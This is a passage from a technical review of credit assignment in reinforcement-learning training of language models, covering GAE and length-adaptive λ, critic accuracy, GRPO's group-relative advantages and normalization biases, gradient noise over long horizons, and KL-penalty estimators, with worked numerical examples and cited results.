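| 1.5 | 0.9993 | 0.99993 | 0.51 | all |

So "length-adaptive" does not imply that the reward reaches the whole response. With α = 0.05, the first token still gets practically nothing from the observed reward at any length. Compared with a fixed 0.95, the formula extends the reach only in responses longer than 400 tokens and shortens it in the rest. (Below 20 tokens it gives a negative λ, so an implementation needs a floor.)

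Length-adaptive λ nevertheless seemed to help a great deal. *VAPO* reports that its full recipe, which makes seven changes to PPO, scored 60% on AIME 2024 when training started from Qwen2.5-32B. The score was 45% without length-adaptive λ, 33% without decoupled GAE, and 11% without critic pretraining. The observed reward barely reaches the early tokens with or without length-adaptive λ, so something else must explain the 15-point gain. Part of it may come from the last tenth of the response, where more of the observed reward now arrives. The advantage estimates for early tokens also average the critic's predictions over a longer stretch (about 500 tokens instead of 20 in a 10,000-token response), which should cancel some of the critic's errors.

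Comparisons with λ = 1 are much less favourable to length-adaptive λ. When Gong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, its average score on four competition test sets was 38.76% with λ = 1 and 38.89% with the adaptive version. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared its own version of the VAPO recipe with PPO at λ = 1. The VAPO version scored 37.6% to PPO's 37.5% on an 8-billion-parameter model, and 32.0% to 34.6% on a 4-billion-parameter one. The recipe changes more than λ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of λ. Still, these results suggest that a length-adaptive λ with a small α helps mostly by avoiding the damage done by a fixed λ of 0.95, and setting λ to 1 would avoid it too.

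In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, Shao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ask whether this formula for λ is optimal or just a well-tuned heuristic, how sensitive it is to α, and how errors in the critic spread through the updates. They also doubt that GAE, even with an adaptive λ, assigns blame precisely enough when one early mistake ruins everything after it. Their analysis is theoretical, with no experiments, so it doesn't show how large these problems are.

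It seems right to question setting λ from response length alone, because the bias from λ below 1 depends on how wrong the critic is. Two responses of 5,000 tokens get the same λ even if the critic predicts one accurately and the other badly. *Le Critique* proposes, as future work, adapting λ to the critic's accuracy. A length-dependent λ can also bias the gradient when the critic is perfect. With a fixed λ, a perfect critic guarantees an unbiased gradient because the later residuals average zero. But a response's length is known only once it ends, so a length-dependent λ depends on tokens generated later. If those tokens also affected the chance of success, the weighted residuals may not average zero, and some bias can remain. This bias is probably small compared with the bias from real critics' errors.

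### Fixing the critic one step at a time

Some developers have a practical reason to keep a critic. GRPO has to sample several responses to each prompt, but *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that complex agent environments often provide only one trajectory per prompt. Qi and colleagues tested which parts of the usual recipe make critics unreliable. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for 1,500 iterations on 1,460 mathematical problems that it could already solve. A sound algorithm should raise the training reward to nearly 100% in this setting, so a failure would suggest a problem with the optimization rather than the model or the data. They changed one component of the recipe at a time and kept each change in later steps.

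Qi and colleagues started with PPO and λ = 1, and the reward rose and then collapsed. PPO limits the ratio by which an update may change a token's probability, which restricts rare tokens more than common ones. Limiting the absolute change in probability instead made training stable. Training became unstable again when they lowered λ to 0.99, but they kept that value as a stress test because any error in the critic would now affect the policy.

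The next change was to bound the critic's output between 0 and 1. The reward was always 0 or 1, but an ordinary critic can output any number, and this one had predicted values outside that range. The bound stabilized the run with λ = 0.99.

Then they set the critic's λ to 1 and left the policy's at 0.99, and rewards became more stable and rose faster. The VC-PPO ablation may not include this comparison.

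This step also showed that explained variance can be misleading when targets are bootstrapped. Engineers often judge a critic by this measure, 1 − Var(target − prediction)/Var(target), where a value near 1 normally indicates a close fit. In the run with bootstrapped targets, it rose quickly towards 1 while the policy's training stayed unstable, because a bootstrapped target contains the critic's own predictions. For a token 5,000 places from the end, λ = 0.99 gives the real outcome a weight of about 10⁻²², and the rest of the target comes from the critic as it was before the update. A critic can match such a target even if its predictions contain no information about the outcome.

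Explained variance becomes informative when it is measured against the observed reward, but even a perfect critic can then score well below 1. If every response has a 50% chance of success until its last few tokens, a perfect critic predicts 0.5 nearly everywhere and explains almost none of the variance. A critic with modest explained variance against observed rewards may therefore be better than one that scores 0.99 against bootstrapped targets.

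Qi and colleagues also stopped dividing the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation. When a policy is nearly optimal, its advantages should shrink, and dividing by their small standard deviation amplifies the remaining noise. In another variant, they gave the correct answer to the critic but not the policy. The critic predicted outcomes better and the training reward rose faster, but scores on AIME 2025, which they used to check for overfitting, peaked earlier and then declined.

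The last step compared settings of the policy's λ. A fixed 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but its AIME score fell after an early peak. With λ = 1 the score didn't fall this way, but learning was slower. The length-adaptive version with α = 0.4 was the best compromise. Yuan and colleagues had found λ = 1 clearly worst, but this experiment repeated a small set of problems for 1,500 iterations, which makes overfitting more likely and slow learning less of a disadvantage.

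The larger experiments show how much the results depend on the critic. Qi and colleagues compared their recipe with a baseline that had the same credit weights, including decoupled and length-adaptive GAE, and lacked only the bounded predictions and the unscaled advantages. On a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, the baseline stopped improving on AIME 2025 after about 100 training steps, while their recipe went on to reach a much higher score. The experiments cover only mathematics and rewards from grading rubrics, and bounding the predictions requires knowing the range of the reward in advance.

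### Can critics tell good steps from bad ones?

If credit can reach a step only through the critic, the critic's predictions must reflect whether that step raised or lowered the chance of success. Wang and colleagues tested this on the 8-billion-parameter model. At five points in training, they took 512 responses and marked nine positions in each, at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length. They had the model write up to 128 continuations from each position and used the share that ended correctly to estimate the true value there. They then checked whether the critic's predictions moved in the same direction as these estimates between neighbouring positions.

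Agreement with an ordinary PPO critic was 50.34% at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, so the critic did no better than chance and got worse with training. In one response, the model wrongly stated that x = 0 was the only solution, and the success rate of its continuations fell by 99 percentage points, but the critic's prediction rose by about 4.

With 128 continuations at each end, the standard error of a change is about 6 percentage points when success is around 50%, so the measured direction of many small changes is partly luck. This would pull even a good critic's score towards 50%. However, counting only changes larger than one standard error made little difference. In a separate comparison with the policy held fixed, it raised a standard critic's score from 50.5% to 51.2%. Reward decay can't explain the scores near 50% either, because these critics learned from observed outcomes,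 with λ = 1.

At λ = 0, the advantage of every token but the last is the change in the critic's prediction, so training with a critic like this one would raise or lower the probability of steps more or less at random. At λ = 0.95, the advantage is a weighted sum of such changes over the next few dozen tokens, which isn't much better.

PPO can still learn with λ = 1, because the multiplier is then R − V(sₜ), and V(sₜ) cannot bias the gradient however wrong it is. If the critic predicted 0.5 everywhere, training would raise the probability of every token in a correct response and lower it for every token in a wrong one. Over many responses, the tokens that tend to lead to correct answers would become more likely. A real critic can improve on this just by learning which prompts are hard, since that removes noise, even if it cannot identify which steps in a response mattered. In the experiments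 of Wang and colleagues, PPO with λ = 1 raised the same model's average on seven mathematical benchmarks from 23.1% to 37.5%. The credit assigned to individual tokens in this run was close to random, since with λ = 1 the difference between two tokens' advantages is exactly the change in the critic's prediction between them. Such token-level credit is the usual argument for using a critic instead of a single score per response.

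This is hard to reconcile with the 41.3% that Yuan and colleagues reached with λ = 0.95, where nearly all credit passes through the critic. Their model was four times as large, and they had pretrained the critic, so their critic may have been better. Sign accuracy also counts every change equally, whereas the gradient depends on how large each change is. A critic that recognized a few decisive steps and guessed at the rest would score near 50% and still be useful. Nobody seems to have measured both the critic's sign accuracy and the trained model's performance in the same run.

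Wang and colleagues propose TPPO, a critic that outputs one number per token, estimating how much that token changes the log-odds of success. By Bayes' rule, this change is the logarithm of the ratio between the token's probability in continuations that succeed and its probability in those that fail. A token twice as likely in successful continuations as in failed ones doubles the odds, raising a 50% chance of success to 67%. The critic adds up these numbers to get the log-odds at each position, and it trains only on final outcomes.

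With the policy held fixed, this critic got the direction right 52.7% of the time, or 53.9% for the larger changes, which is only slightly above chance. Yet the trained model averaged 45.9% on the seven benchmarks, up from 37.5% with PPO. Since all these results used λ = 1, much of the gain may come from more accurate values, which reduce noise, and only a little from better credit for individual steps. TPPO also stayed ahead of PPO with the policy's λ at 0.95, and at 0 with changes measured over whole segments of text.

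### Counting distance in segments

Gong and colleagues blame how often GAE uses the critic's predictions. Most tokens only complete a phrase, yet GAE mixes in another unreliable prediction at each one. Their method applies λ only where a new segment of reasoning seems to begin, which they identify by a token the model gave a probability below 0.2. Within a segment, the decay factor is 1. Only λ changes in the usual recursion, so the method adds almost no computation.

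This measures the estimator horizon in surprising tokens instead of all tokens. If 5% of the tokens in an 8,000-token response start a new segment, credit from the end crosses 400 boundaries to reach the first token. With λ = 0.95, the final residual has a weight of about 10⁻⁹ there, compared with about 10⁻¹⁷⁸ under ordinary GAE. Both weights are effectively zero, so a long response still depends on the critic. But the critic now has to be accurate at 400 places instead of 8,000, and the observed reward keeps an appreciable weight over the last 20 or so segments, or about 400 tokens.

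A theorem supports the idea under two assumptions: all segments have the same length M, and the critic's error may grow exponentially with the distance from the end, at a rate set by a constant β. The bound on the bias at the first token is then proportional to

1 + (1−λ)/(e^(M/β) − λ)

The 1 comes from the critic's error at the current position, which does not bias the gradient, so only the fraction matters. With λ = 0.95 and β = 1,000 tokens, the fraction falls from 0.98 for single tokens to 0.32 for 100-token segments.

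Across four test sets, the segment method averaged 40.98%, about two points above both λ = 1 and the adaptive λ. It beat λ = 1 on all four but scored below the adaptive λ on AMC. Gong and colleagues also estimated true advantages by running 32 continuations from each end of sampled segments. The segment method's estimates correlated better with these reference values than GAE's did at any λ they tried. However, the reference assigns the same value to every token in a segment, which suits a method that applies no decay inside segments.

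The theorem explains less of this than it appears to, because it covers only equal segments, and cutting responses into equal segments did not make training more efficient in preliminary experiments. Using the critic less often is therefore not enough. The benefit seems to depend on where the boundaries fall, possibly because critics are more reliable at some points in a response than at others.

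## Group-relative advantages: one score for every token

Many developers avoid the problems of critics by training without one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group relative policy optimization*, which drops the critic because a critic takes a lot of memory and compute, and because it is hard to make a critic accurate at every token when only the last token earns a reward.

In GRPO, the model writes a group of G responses to the same prompt, and a program or a reward model scores each one. The trainer subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and gives the result to every token in that response:

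Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

It then averages the token gradients within each response, and averages the responses. (GRPO's KL term goes directly into the loss, so it does not affect these advantages.)

Suppose a group has four responses and only the first is correct. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

| Response | Tokens | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage | Advantage per token, × 1,000 |
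|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 | +3.46 |
| B | 250 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −2.31 |
| C | 500 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −1.15 |
| D | 2,000 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.29 |

Every token in A has an advantage of +1.73, whether it belongs to the step that solved the problem or to a remark that made no difference. The last column shows the effect of averaging over the tokens in a response.

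With γ = 1 and λ = 1, GAE gives the advantage R − V(sₜ). Apart from the normalization, GRPO uses the same estimator with the group's mean reward in place of V(sₜ). The final reward therefore has a credit weight of 1 at every token, and the estimator horizon is the whole response. Because GRPO has one baseline per prompt instead of one per token, all tokens in a response get the same advantage.

The group's mean includes the response's own score, which shrinks the expected gradient but doesn't change its direction. In a group of four, response A's advantage before normalization is ¾ of A's score minus ¼ of the sum of the other three scores. The other responses don't depend on A's tokens, so their scores contribute nothing to the gradient on average. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* shows that the expected gradient for a group of G responses is (1 − 1/G) times the true gradient, or three quarters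 of it for a group of four.

### Why uniform credit can be right on average

Call the baseline b. If we average R − b over everything that could follow token aₜ, we get

Q(sₜ, aₜ) − b = A(sₜ, aₜ) + [V(sₜ) − b]

The part in brackets does not depend on the chosen token, so it drops out on average, as any baseline does. This leaves the token's true advantage, even though no single response contains an estimate of it.

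Suppose a model is solving an equation and chooses equally often between factoring, which succeeds 70% of the time, and expanding, which succeeds 30% of the time. With a baseline of 0.5, factoring gets +0.5 in seven responses out of ten and −0.5 in the other three, averaging +0.2. Expanding averages −0.2. Suppose the model also chooses between writing "so" and "thus", which doesn't affect the answer. Each word gets +0.5 as often as −0.5, so its average is zero. "Factor" and "so" get identical credit in any one response, and their scores differ only when averaged over many responses.

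This argument is exact only when responses are sampled from the current policy, without the normalizations or PPO's limits on each update. It also needs enough samples, because a token that appears only once in a training run receives whatever credit its response happened to receive.

### Changes of scale and changes of reach

Most modifications of GRPO change how much a whole response or prompt counts, but not the weight of an early token relative to a late one.

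Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a difficulty bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, and their variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), omitting it shrinks the advantages nearly threefold when one response in eight is correct, and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. The division also changes the objective. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) builds on an earlier result that GRPO with large groups in effect maximizes 2·arcsin(√p) for each prompt, where p is the chance of success. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01.

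With scores of 0 or 1 and groups of 16, any group containing both scores has a standard deviation of at least 0.24, which limits the distortion. Continuous scores have no such minimum. In one simulated control task, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* found that the largest group standard deviations grew to hundreds of times the smallest, and the normalized version performed worse.

Dividing by response length favours long responses among wrong ones and short responses among correct ones. In the example, each token in the wrong response D gets an eighth of the penalty that each token in B gets. Liu and colleagues argue that this bias may explain part of the growth in response length during the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which many people took as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. They also found the same division in all the popular open-source PPO implementations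 they examined. Dr. GRPO removes the division, and in their experiments wrong responses then stopped getting longer. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 43.3% on AIME 2024.

The length bias can therefore change what a model learns, although D's first token still has the same weight as its last. An early choice that tends to produce long failures gets a lighter penalty than one that produces short failures.

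DAPO, the version of GRPO that *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses, divides by the total number of tokens in the group (3,250 in the example), so every token in a wrong response gets the same penalty. It also discards groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong, which have zero advantage anyway. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out that advantages in the remaining groups are biased, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias. With groups of four and a 10% chance of success, a correct response's true advantage is 0.9, but its average estimate in the remaining groups is only about 0.68. With a 90% chance of success, the true advantage is 0.1 and the average estimate is about 0.28. This bias also affects how much a prompt counts, but all tokens within a response still have the same advantage.

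Rewards for intermediate steps change how credit varies along a response. In the second version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a model scores each reasoning step, and the trainer normalizes these scores across the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of its own step and all later ones. If a response has three steps with normalized scores of +1, −0.5 and +0.5, tokens in the first step get +1, those in the second get 0, and those in the third get +0.5. The sum still runs to the end of the response with no discount, but a good step now gets credit from its own score rather than only through its effect on the final answer.

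In this version, subtracting the mean also penalizes each step. If the average step scores 0.6, adding a sound step that scores 0.5 lowers the advantage of every token before it. An ordinary baseline doesn't change the objective, but this one does, because the total subtracted depends on how many steps the model writes.

Length limits change the horizon. If a response needs 9,000 tokens and the limit is 8,192, it is cut off before its answer can earn a reward. Trainers often score such a response 0, which lowers the probability of all its tokens, including the first, if other responses in the group succeed. The terminal agents in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* also scored 0 when they reached a limit. Other trainers mask unfinished responses, leaving them out of the loss, so their tokens get neither credit nor blame and the model isn't penalized for failing to finish in time.

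### The noise from a long horizon

How fast the gradient's noise can grow with the length of an episode depends on how the episode pays its rewards. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* gives a proof for the simplest estimator, which multiplies the summed gradients of an episode's H actions by the total reward:

ĝ = R · (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_H), where Xₜ = ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Whatever happened earlier, Xₜ averages zero over the policy's choices at step t. The products of X's from different steps therefore average zero as well, and the expected squared length of the sum is the sum of the expected squared lengths. If each of these is at most C, the total is at most CH. Multiplying by a terminal reward between 0 and 1 can't increase it, so

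Var(ĝ) ≤ CH

If the episode instead pays a reward of up to r at every step, the total can reach Hr. Squaring it adds two more factors of H:

Var(ĝ) ≤ Cr²H³

Some of that cubic growth only reflects larger rewards. If the trainer divides the total by H, the bound is again proportional to H. Learning depends on the *noise scale* ν, the variance of the gradient estimate divided by the squared length of its mean. If the true gradient doesn't shrink as H grows, ν grows at most in proportion to H. Increasing H from 500 to 50,000 tokens could then require batches up to 100 times as large for an equally accurate gradient.

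The proof does not cover GRPO's group mean, bootstrapped advantages, or averages over responses of different lengths. But measurements on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, fit the bound's scaling well. The variance stayed near 2% of the bound as episodes went from 5 actions to 200, so it grew roughly in proportion to the horizon. GRPO's noise scale rose 28-fold, from 144 to 4,032, as the horizon grew 40-fold.

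### When a critic is worth its cost

A critic can reduce this noise at the price of some bias from bootstrapping, whereas larger batches reduce the noise but not the bias. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* describes the trade-off with two numbers for each estimator: its noise scale ν and its alignment c, which is the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true gradient. For a batch of B episodes, the expected cosine between the estimated gradient and the true one is approximately

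c / √(1 + ν/B)

Suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000, and PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 1,000. With 100 episodes, the cosines are about 0.16 for GRPO and 0.24 for PPO, so PPO's update points in a better direction. With 65,536 episodes, the cosines are 0.97 for GRPO and 0.79 for PPO, so GRPO's update is better. The two cosines are equal at about 4,300 episodes.

The paper tests this account in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. GRPO and PPO used the same policy objective and the same number of episodes per update, and each episode had a single reward at the end. There were three kinds of task:

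- **Control:** a pendulum and HalfCheetah, with 5, 25 or 200 actions, batches of 4 to 65,536 episodes, and five random seeds.
- **Mathematics:** Qwen2.5-3B, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens, batches of 4 to 4,096, and three seeds.
- **Terminal agents:** Qwen3.5-4B running shell commands for up to 64 turns in a context of 65,536 tokens, with batches of 128, 512 and 2,048, and one seed.

PPO used a length-adaptive λ with three values of α. At the first token, the final reward has a weight of about 0.00005 with α = 0.1, 0.14 with α = 0.5 and 0.51 with α = 1.5. The table gives the smallest batch size from which GRPO led or, where the two ended level, from which PPO no longer led. A lead means a difference of more than two standard errors.

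| Task | Against α = 0.1 | Against α = 0.5 | Against α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 | GRPO leads from 65,536 | level from 65,536 | level from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
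| HalfCheetah, 25 | GRPO leads from 4,096 | level from 16,384 | PPO still leads |
| HalfCheetah, 200 | level from 256 | PPO still leads | PPO still leads |
| Mathematics | GRPO leads from 1,024 | level from 1,024 | level from 256 |
| Terminal agents | not tested | level from 2,048 | level from 2,048 |

In the control tasks, GRPO generally needed larger batches to catch up as episodes got longer. This is the best evidence here that the horizon matters, because the rest of the setup stayed the same. GRPO also overtook α = 0.1 more often than it overtook the other settings, as one would expect if relying heavily on the critic reduces alignment in a way that larger batches can't fix.

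In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1 scored almost the same as PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size. Bootstrapping therefore seems to have added little, and PPO's lead over GRPO in these tasks probably came mostly from a less noisy baseline.

In mathematics, the best PPO version averaged 43.0% on five benchmarks with batches of 4, compared with 40.3% for GRPO. With batches of 4,096, GRPO scored 48.1% and the three PPO versions scored from 46.9% to 48.2%. The terminal agents' average scores on two benchmarks were:

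| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO with α = 0.5 and batches of 128 roughly matched GRPO with batches of 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The PPO figure leaves out about 50 GPU-hours for pretraining the critic, which all the PPO runs shared, but PPO would still use less compute if all 50 were added to a single run. With batches of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29% less compute.

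However, the evidence from terminal agents is limited. Each score comes from one training run, and the standard errors cover only eight repeated evaluations of the final model, so they leave out variation between training runs. The claim that GRPO catches up at a batch size of 2,048, the largest tested, is based on three runs. The mathematics and terminal experiments also differ in model, data and training system, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the horizon. Noise scale and alignment were measured across training only in the control tasks.

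The critics also had information that the policy did not, such as reference answers or the hidden tests. In mathematics, removing this information changed accuracy on held-out problems by at most 0.9 points. Qi and colleagues found a stronger result for critics. Their recipe, with one response per prompt, matched or beat Dr. GRPO with 16 responses per prompt when both used the same total number of responses. One of those comparisons allowed responses of up to 24,000 tokens, a length at which one would expect a critic to help more.

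### A different baseline at each token

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, try to reduce GRPO's noise without adding a critic. A response whose gradient is large adds more noise, so they move the baseline closer to that response's score. They define the energy Wₜ as the sum of the squared lengths of the token gradients up to position t. The baseline at that position is the average of the group's scores, weighted by energy:

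bₜ = Σᵢ Wₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ · Rᵢ / Σᵢ Wₜ⁽ⁱ⁾

If the correct response among four has an energy of 60 at some position and the other three have 20 each, the baseline there is 0.5 instead of 0.25, so the correct response gets +0.5 and the others get −0.5 each.

Computing every token's gradient separately would take far too much computation, so the method approximates the gradient's squared length as 1 − 2π(aₜ) + Σᵥ π(v)², where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is nearly zero for a token the model was almost sure of and 0.5 for a choice between two equally likely tokens. Noise therefore depends heavily on how many uncertain choices a response contains. Li and colleagues found that longer responses in a group tended to have less total energy, so token count alone is a poor measure of a response's noise.

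They trained on mathematical problems, in one setting without tools and in another where the model could run Python for up to five turns:

| Baseline | AIME 2024, no tools | AIME 2025, no tools | AIME 2024, with Python | AIME 2025, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.35 | 25.31 | 27.60 | 18.54 |
| One energy-weighted baseline per prompt | 33.13 | 30.10 | 30.63 | 21.15 |
| Optimal token baseline | 37.29 | 30.31 | 41.46 | 28.13 |

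Groups of 4 also performed about as well as groups of 32, using 66% fewer total tokens without tools and 68% fewer with Python. Training remained stable with twice the maximum response length (16,000 tokens) or twice the maximum number of turns (10). These are good results, but the table gives each method's best test score during training, which is higher than the score to expect from a checkpoint chosen without looking at the test.

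The final reward's weight is still 1 at every token, so the method doesn't change the reach. The advantages now vary along a response, but the baseline at position 300 is the same for every response in the group, so it doesn't show whether a token there helped. A small group also introduces some bias. With GRPO's plain mean, including a response's own score in the baseline only shortens the expected gradient. In this method, a response's weight in the baseline depends partly on the token that gets the credit, so the gradient's direction can change too. Li and colleagues consider this bias negligible, and it shrinks as the group grows, but they recommend groups of four.

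### Giving some tokens less credit

Responses to the same prompt often begin with the same words, and Tran and colleagues use this overlap to separate useful tokens from useless ones. They arrange the responses in a tree and estimate the value of each shared beginning as the average score of the responses that contain it. They then add the change in this value at each token to GRPO's usual advantage. The change is zero except where responses diverge. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, their method reached 91.0% accuracy on MATH, compared with 87.6% for GRPO. But once a response has diverged from all the others, its estimated value stays equal to its own score, so in long responses most of the extra credit goes to tokens near the beginning.

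Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Implausible Tokens Get Reinforced*, focus on mistakes inside correct responses. A model may make an arithmetic slip, notice it and still answer correctly, and GRPO then reinforces the slip along with everything else. They call this *positive-credit contamination*. Their method, tail-aware credit calibration, looks for tokens that were much less likely than the context would suggest:

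risk = −log π(aₜ | sₜ) − Hₜ + log α

Here Hₜ is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is the average surprise expected at that point, and α sets the threshold. A token with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6. That is far above average where the entropy is 0.5, but close to average where the entropy is 4, and there the token may be useful exploration. If the risk is positive, the trainer reduces the token's credit in responses with positive advantages and leaves its penalty in other responses unchanged.

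Lou and colleagues simulated episodes made of independent steps, each with its own reward. Giving every step the episode's overall advantage worked worse than crediting each step with its own reward, and the gap widened with longer episodes, fewer good actions and smaller groups. Because the other steps' rewards are pure noise for any given step, the gap measures how much that noise slows learning. Uniform credit still discourages bad steps on average, since a slip that lowers the chance of a correct answer has a negative average multiplier.

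The correction also introduces a bias. Suppose an unusual token has no effect on success, and half the responses containing it are correct. If correct responses earn it +0.5 and incorrect ones −0.5, its average credit is zero. If the trainer cuts the positive credit to 40%, the average falls to −0.15, so training makes the token less likely. The correction therefore favors text that is already typical for the model, which could well help by suppressing slips and garbled text. Across three language models, Lou and colleagues report higher scores than GRPO-style baselines on six mathematical and two scientific benchmarks, and more stable long training runs.

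## The KL penalty: which later tokens an action pays for

Many training runs maximize more than the reward. The trainer keeps a frozen model, usually a copy of the starting model, as the *reference policy* π_ref and penalizes the trained model for departing from it. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so training maximizes

E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

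Developers use this penalty to keep the model's language from drifting, to stop it from exploiting flaws in a reward model, and to preserve what it learned earlier. Every token can add to the divergence, so the penalty has its own horizon, which may differ from the reward's in the same run.

### Splitting the divergence by token

Write dₜ for the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for the token at position t:

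dₜ = log π(aₜ | sₜ) − log π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratio for the whole response is the sum of the dₜ. The divergence is the average of that sum over the trained model's own responses:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat is a factor of e, or about 2.7, in probability.

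Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, split the gradient of this quantity into two parts:

∇KL = E[ Σₜ dₜ · ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ] + E[ Σₜ (dₜ₊₁ + … + d_T) · ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The first part is the gradient of each token's own divergence, with the preceding text held fixed. The second part arises because a token changes the text that follows, and the two models may diverge more in some continuations than in others. Divergence at earlier positions drops out, just as earlier rewards drop out of an ordinary policy gradient.

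Suppose a model can open a proof directly or by contradiction, and both it and the reference choose each opening half the time, so the opening itself adds no divergence. After a direct opening the model writes exactly as the reference would, but after an opening by contradiction it diverges by 6 nats over the rest of the proof. With β = 0.05, the second part of the gradient penalises proof by contradiction by 0.3, so training favours that opening only if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.3. The first part has no effect on the opening and only pulls the later tokens back towards the reference, one at a time.

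### Reward or loss

A trainer can add the penalty in two places, one of which is the reward. Subtracting βdₜ from the reward at each token makes the penalty part of the return. With γ = 1 and λ = 1, each token's multiplier then includes the divergence at that token and all later ones, which covers both parts of the gradient. Early work on learning from human preferences used this method.

GRPO instead adds an estimate of each token's divergence to the loss, and the software differentiates that estimate. It can't differentiate through the random sampling that produced the text, so the second part of the gradient is missing. In a standard GRPO run, the final reward therefore affects the update for every token, while the penalty for a token's divergence affects only the update for that token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this omission remains even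 when every response comes from the current model.

### K1 and K3

The choice of estimate matters as well. The two most common are K1, which is dₜ itself, and K3, which is

r − 1 − log r, where r = π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ)

K1 and K3 both average to the true divergence. K1 is negative for any token that the model now chooses less often than the reference does. K3 is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. However, an estimate with the right average value can still have a gradient with the wrong average. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about this problem.

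Suppose the reference gives one token a probability of 10% and another 1%, and training has swapped them, so the first now has 1% and the second 10%. A sensible penalty should make the first token more likely again and the second less likely. The table shows the push on each token when the model samples it, as a multiple of β, counting only that token's own divergence. Positive numbers make the token more likely. The last column shows what happened when Shah and colleagues trained language models.

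| Estimate and placement | Token that fell from 10% to 1% | Token that rose from 1% to 10% | Includes later divergence | Correct average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward | +2.3 | −2.3 | yes | yes | stable |
| K3 in reward | −6.7 | −1.4 | yes | no | collapsed |
| K1 in loss | −1 | −1 | no | no | unstable |
| K3 in loss | +9 | −0.9 | no | no | stable |

When K1 is in the loss, its gradient pushes equally on every sampled token, regardless of the token's probability under the reference model. These pushes average to zero, so K1 adds noise but no penalty. Putting K3 in the reward is worse, because it pushes hardest against tokens that have already become too rare relative to the reference model.

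K3 in the loss, GRPO's usual choice, does pull the model back toward the reference, but at each token it follows the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead of the intended KL(π ‖ π_ref). Tang and Munos show that this leads to a different final policy once there is a reward to maximize. If we treat a whole response as one action and the reference succeeds 30% of the time, their formula gives a final success rate of about 96.6% with β = 0.05, whereas the intended penalty would allow a rate of almost 100%.

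Changing the order back is easy. The average gradient of ½dₜ², an estimate known as K2, is exactly the first part of the correct gradient. But using K2 in the loss still leaves out divergence at later tokens.

### Results from training

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens and β from 0.05 to 1. The baseline for each response was the average score of the other four responses to the same prompt. With K3 in the reward, training collapsed partially or completely at every β. With K1 in the loss, training was unstable at some values of β for Qwen and at all but one for Llama.

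The two stable settings gave different results. With β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by these average relative margins:

| Model | Mathematics | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

Larger values of β lowered the scores in both settings. In a further test, using K3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient, also outperformed using it in the loss alone.

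These comparisons don't show whether the gain comes from including later tokens in the penalty, because each one changes two things. Moving from K3 in the loss to a correct gradient adds the later tokens and also reverses the order of the models in the divergence. Using K2 in the loss would have separated the two effects, but Shah and colleagues left it out because it is a biased estimate of the divergence. They also measured the models' entropy and divergence from the reference during training, but neither explained the gap in scores.

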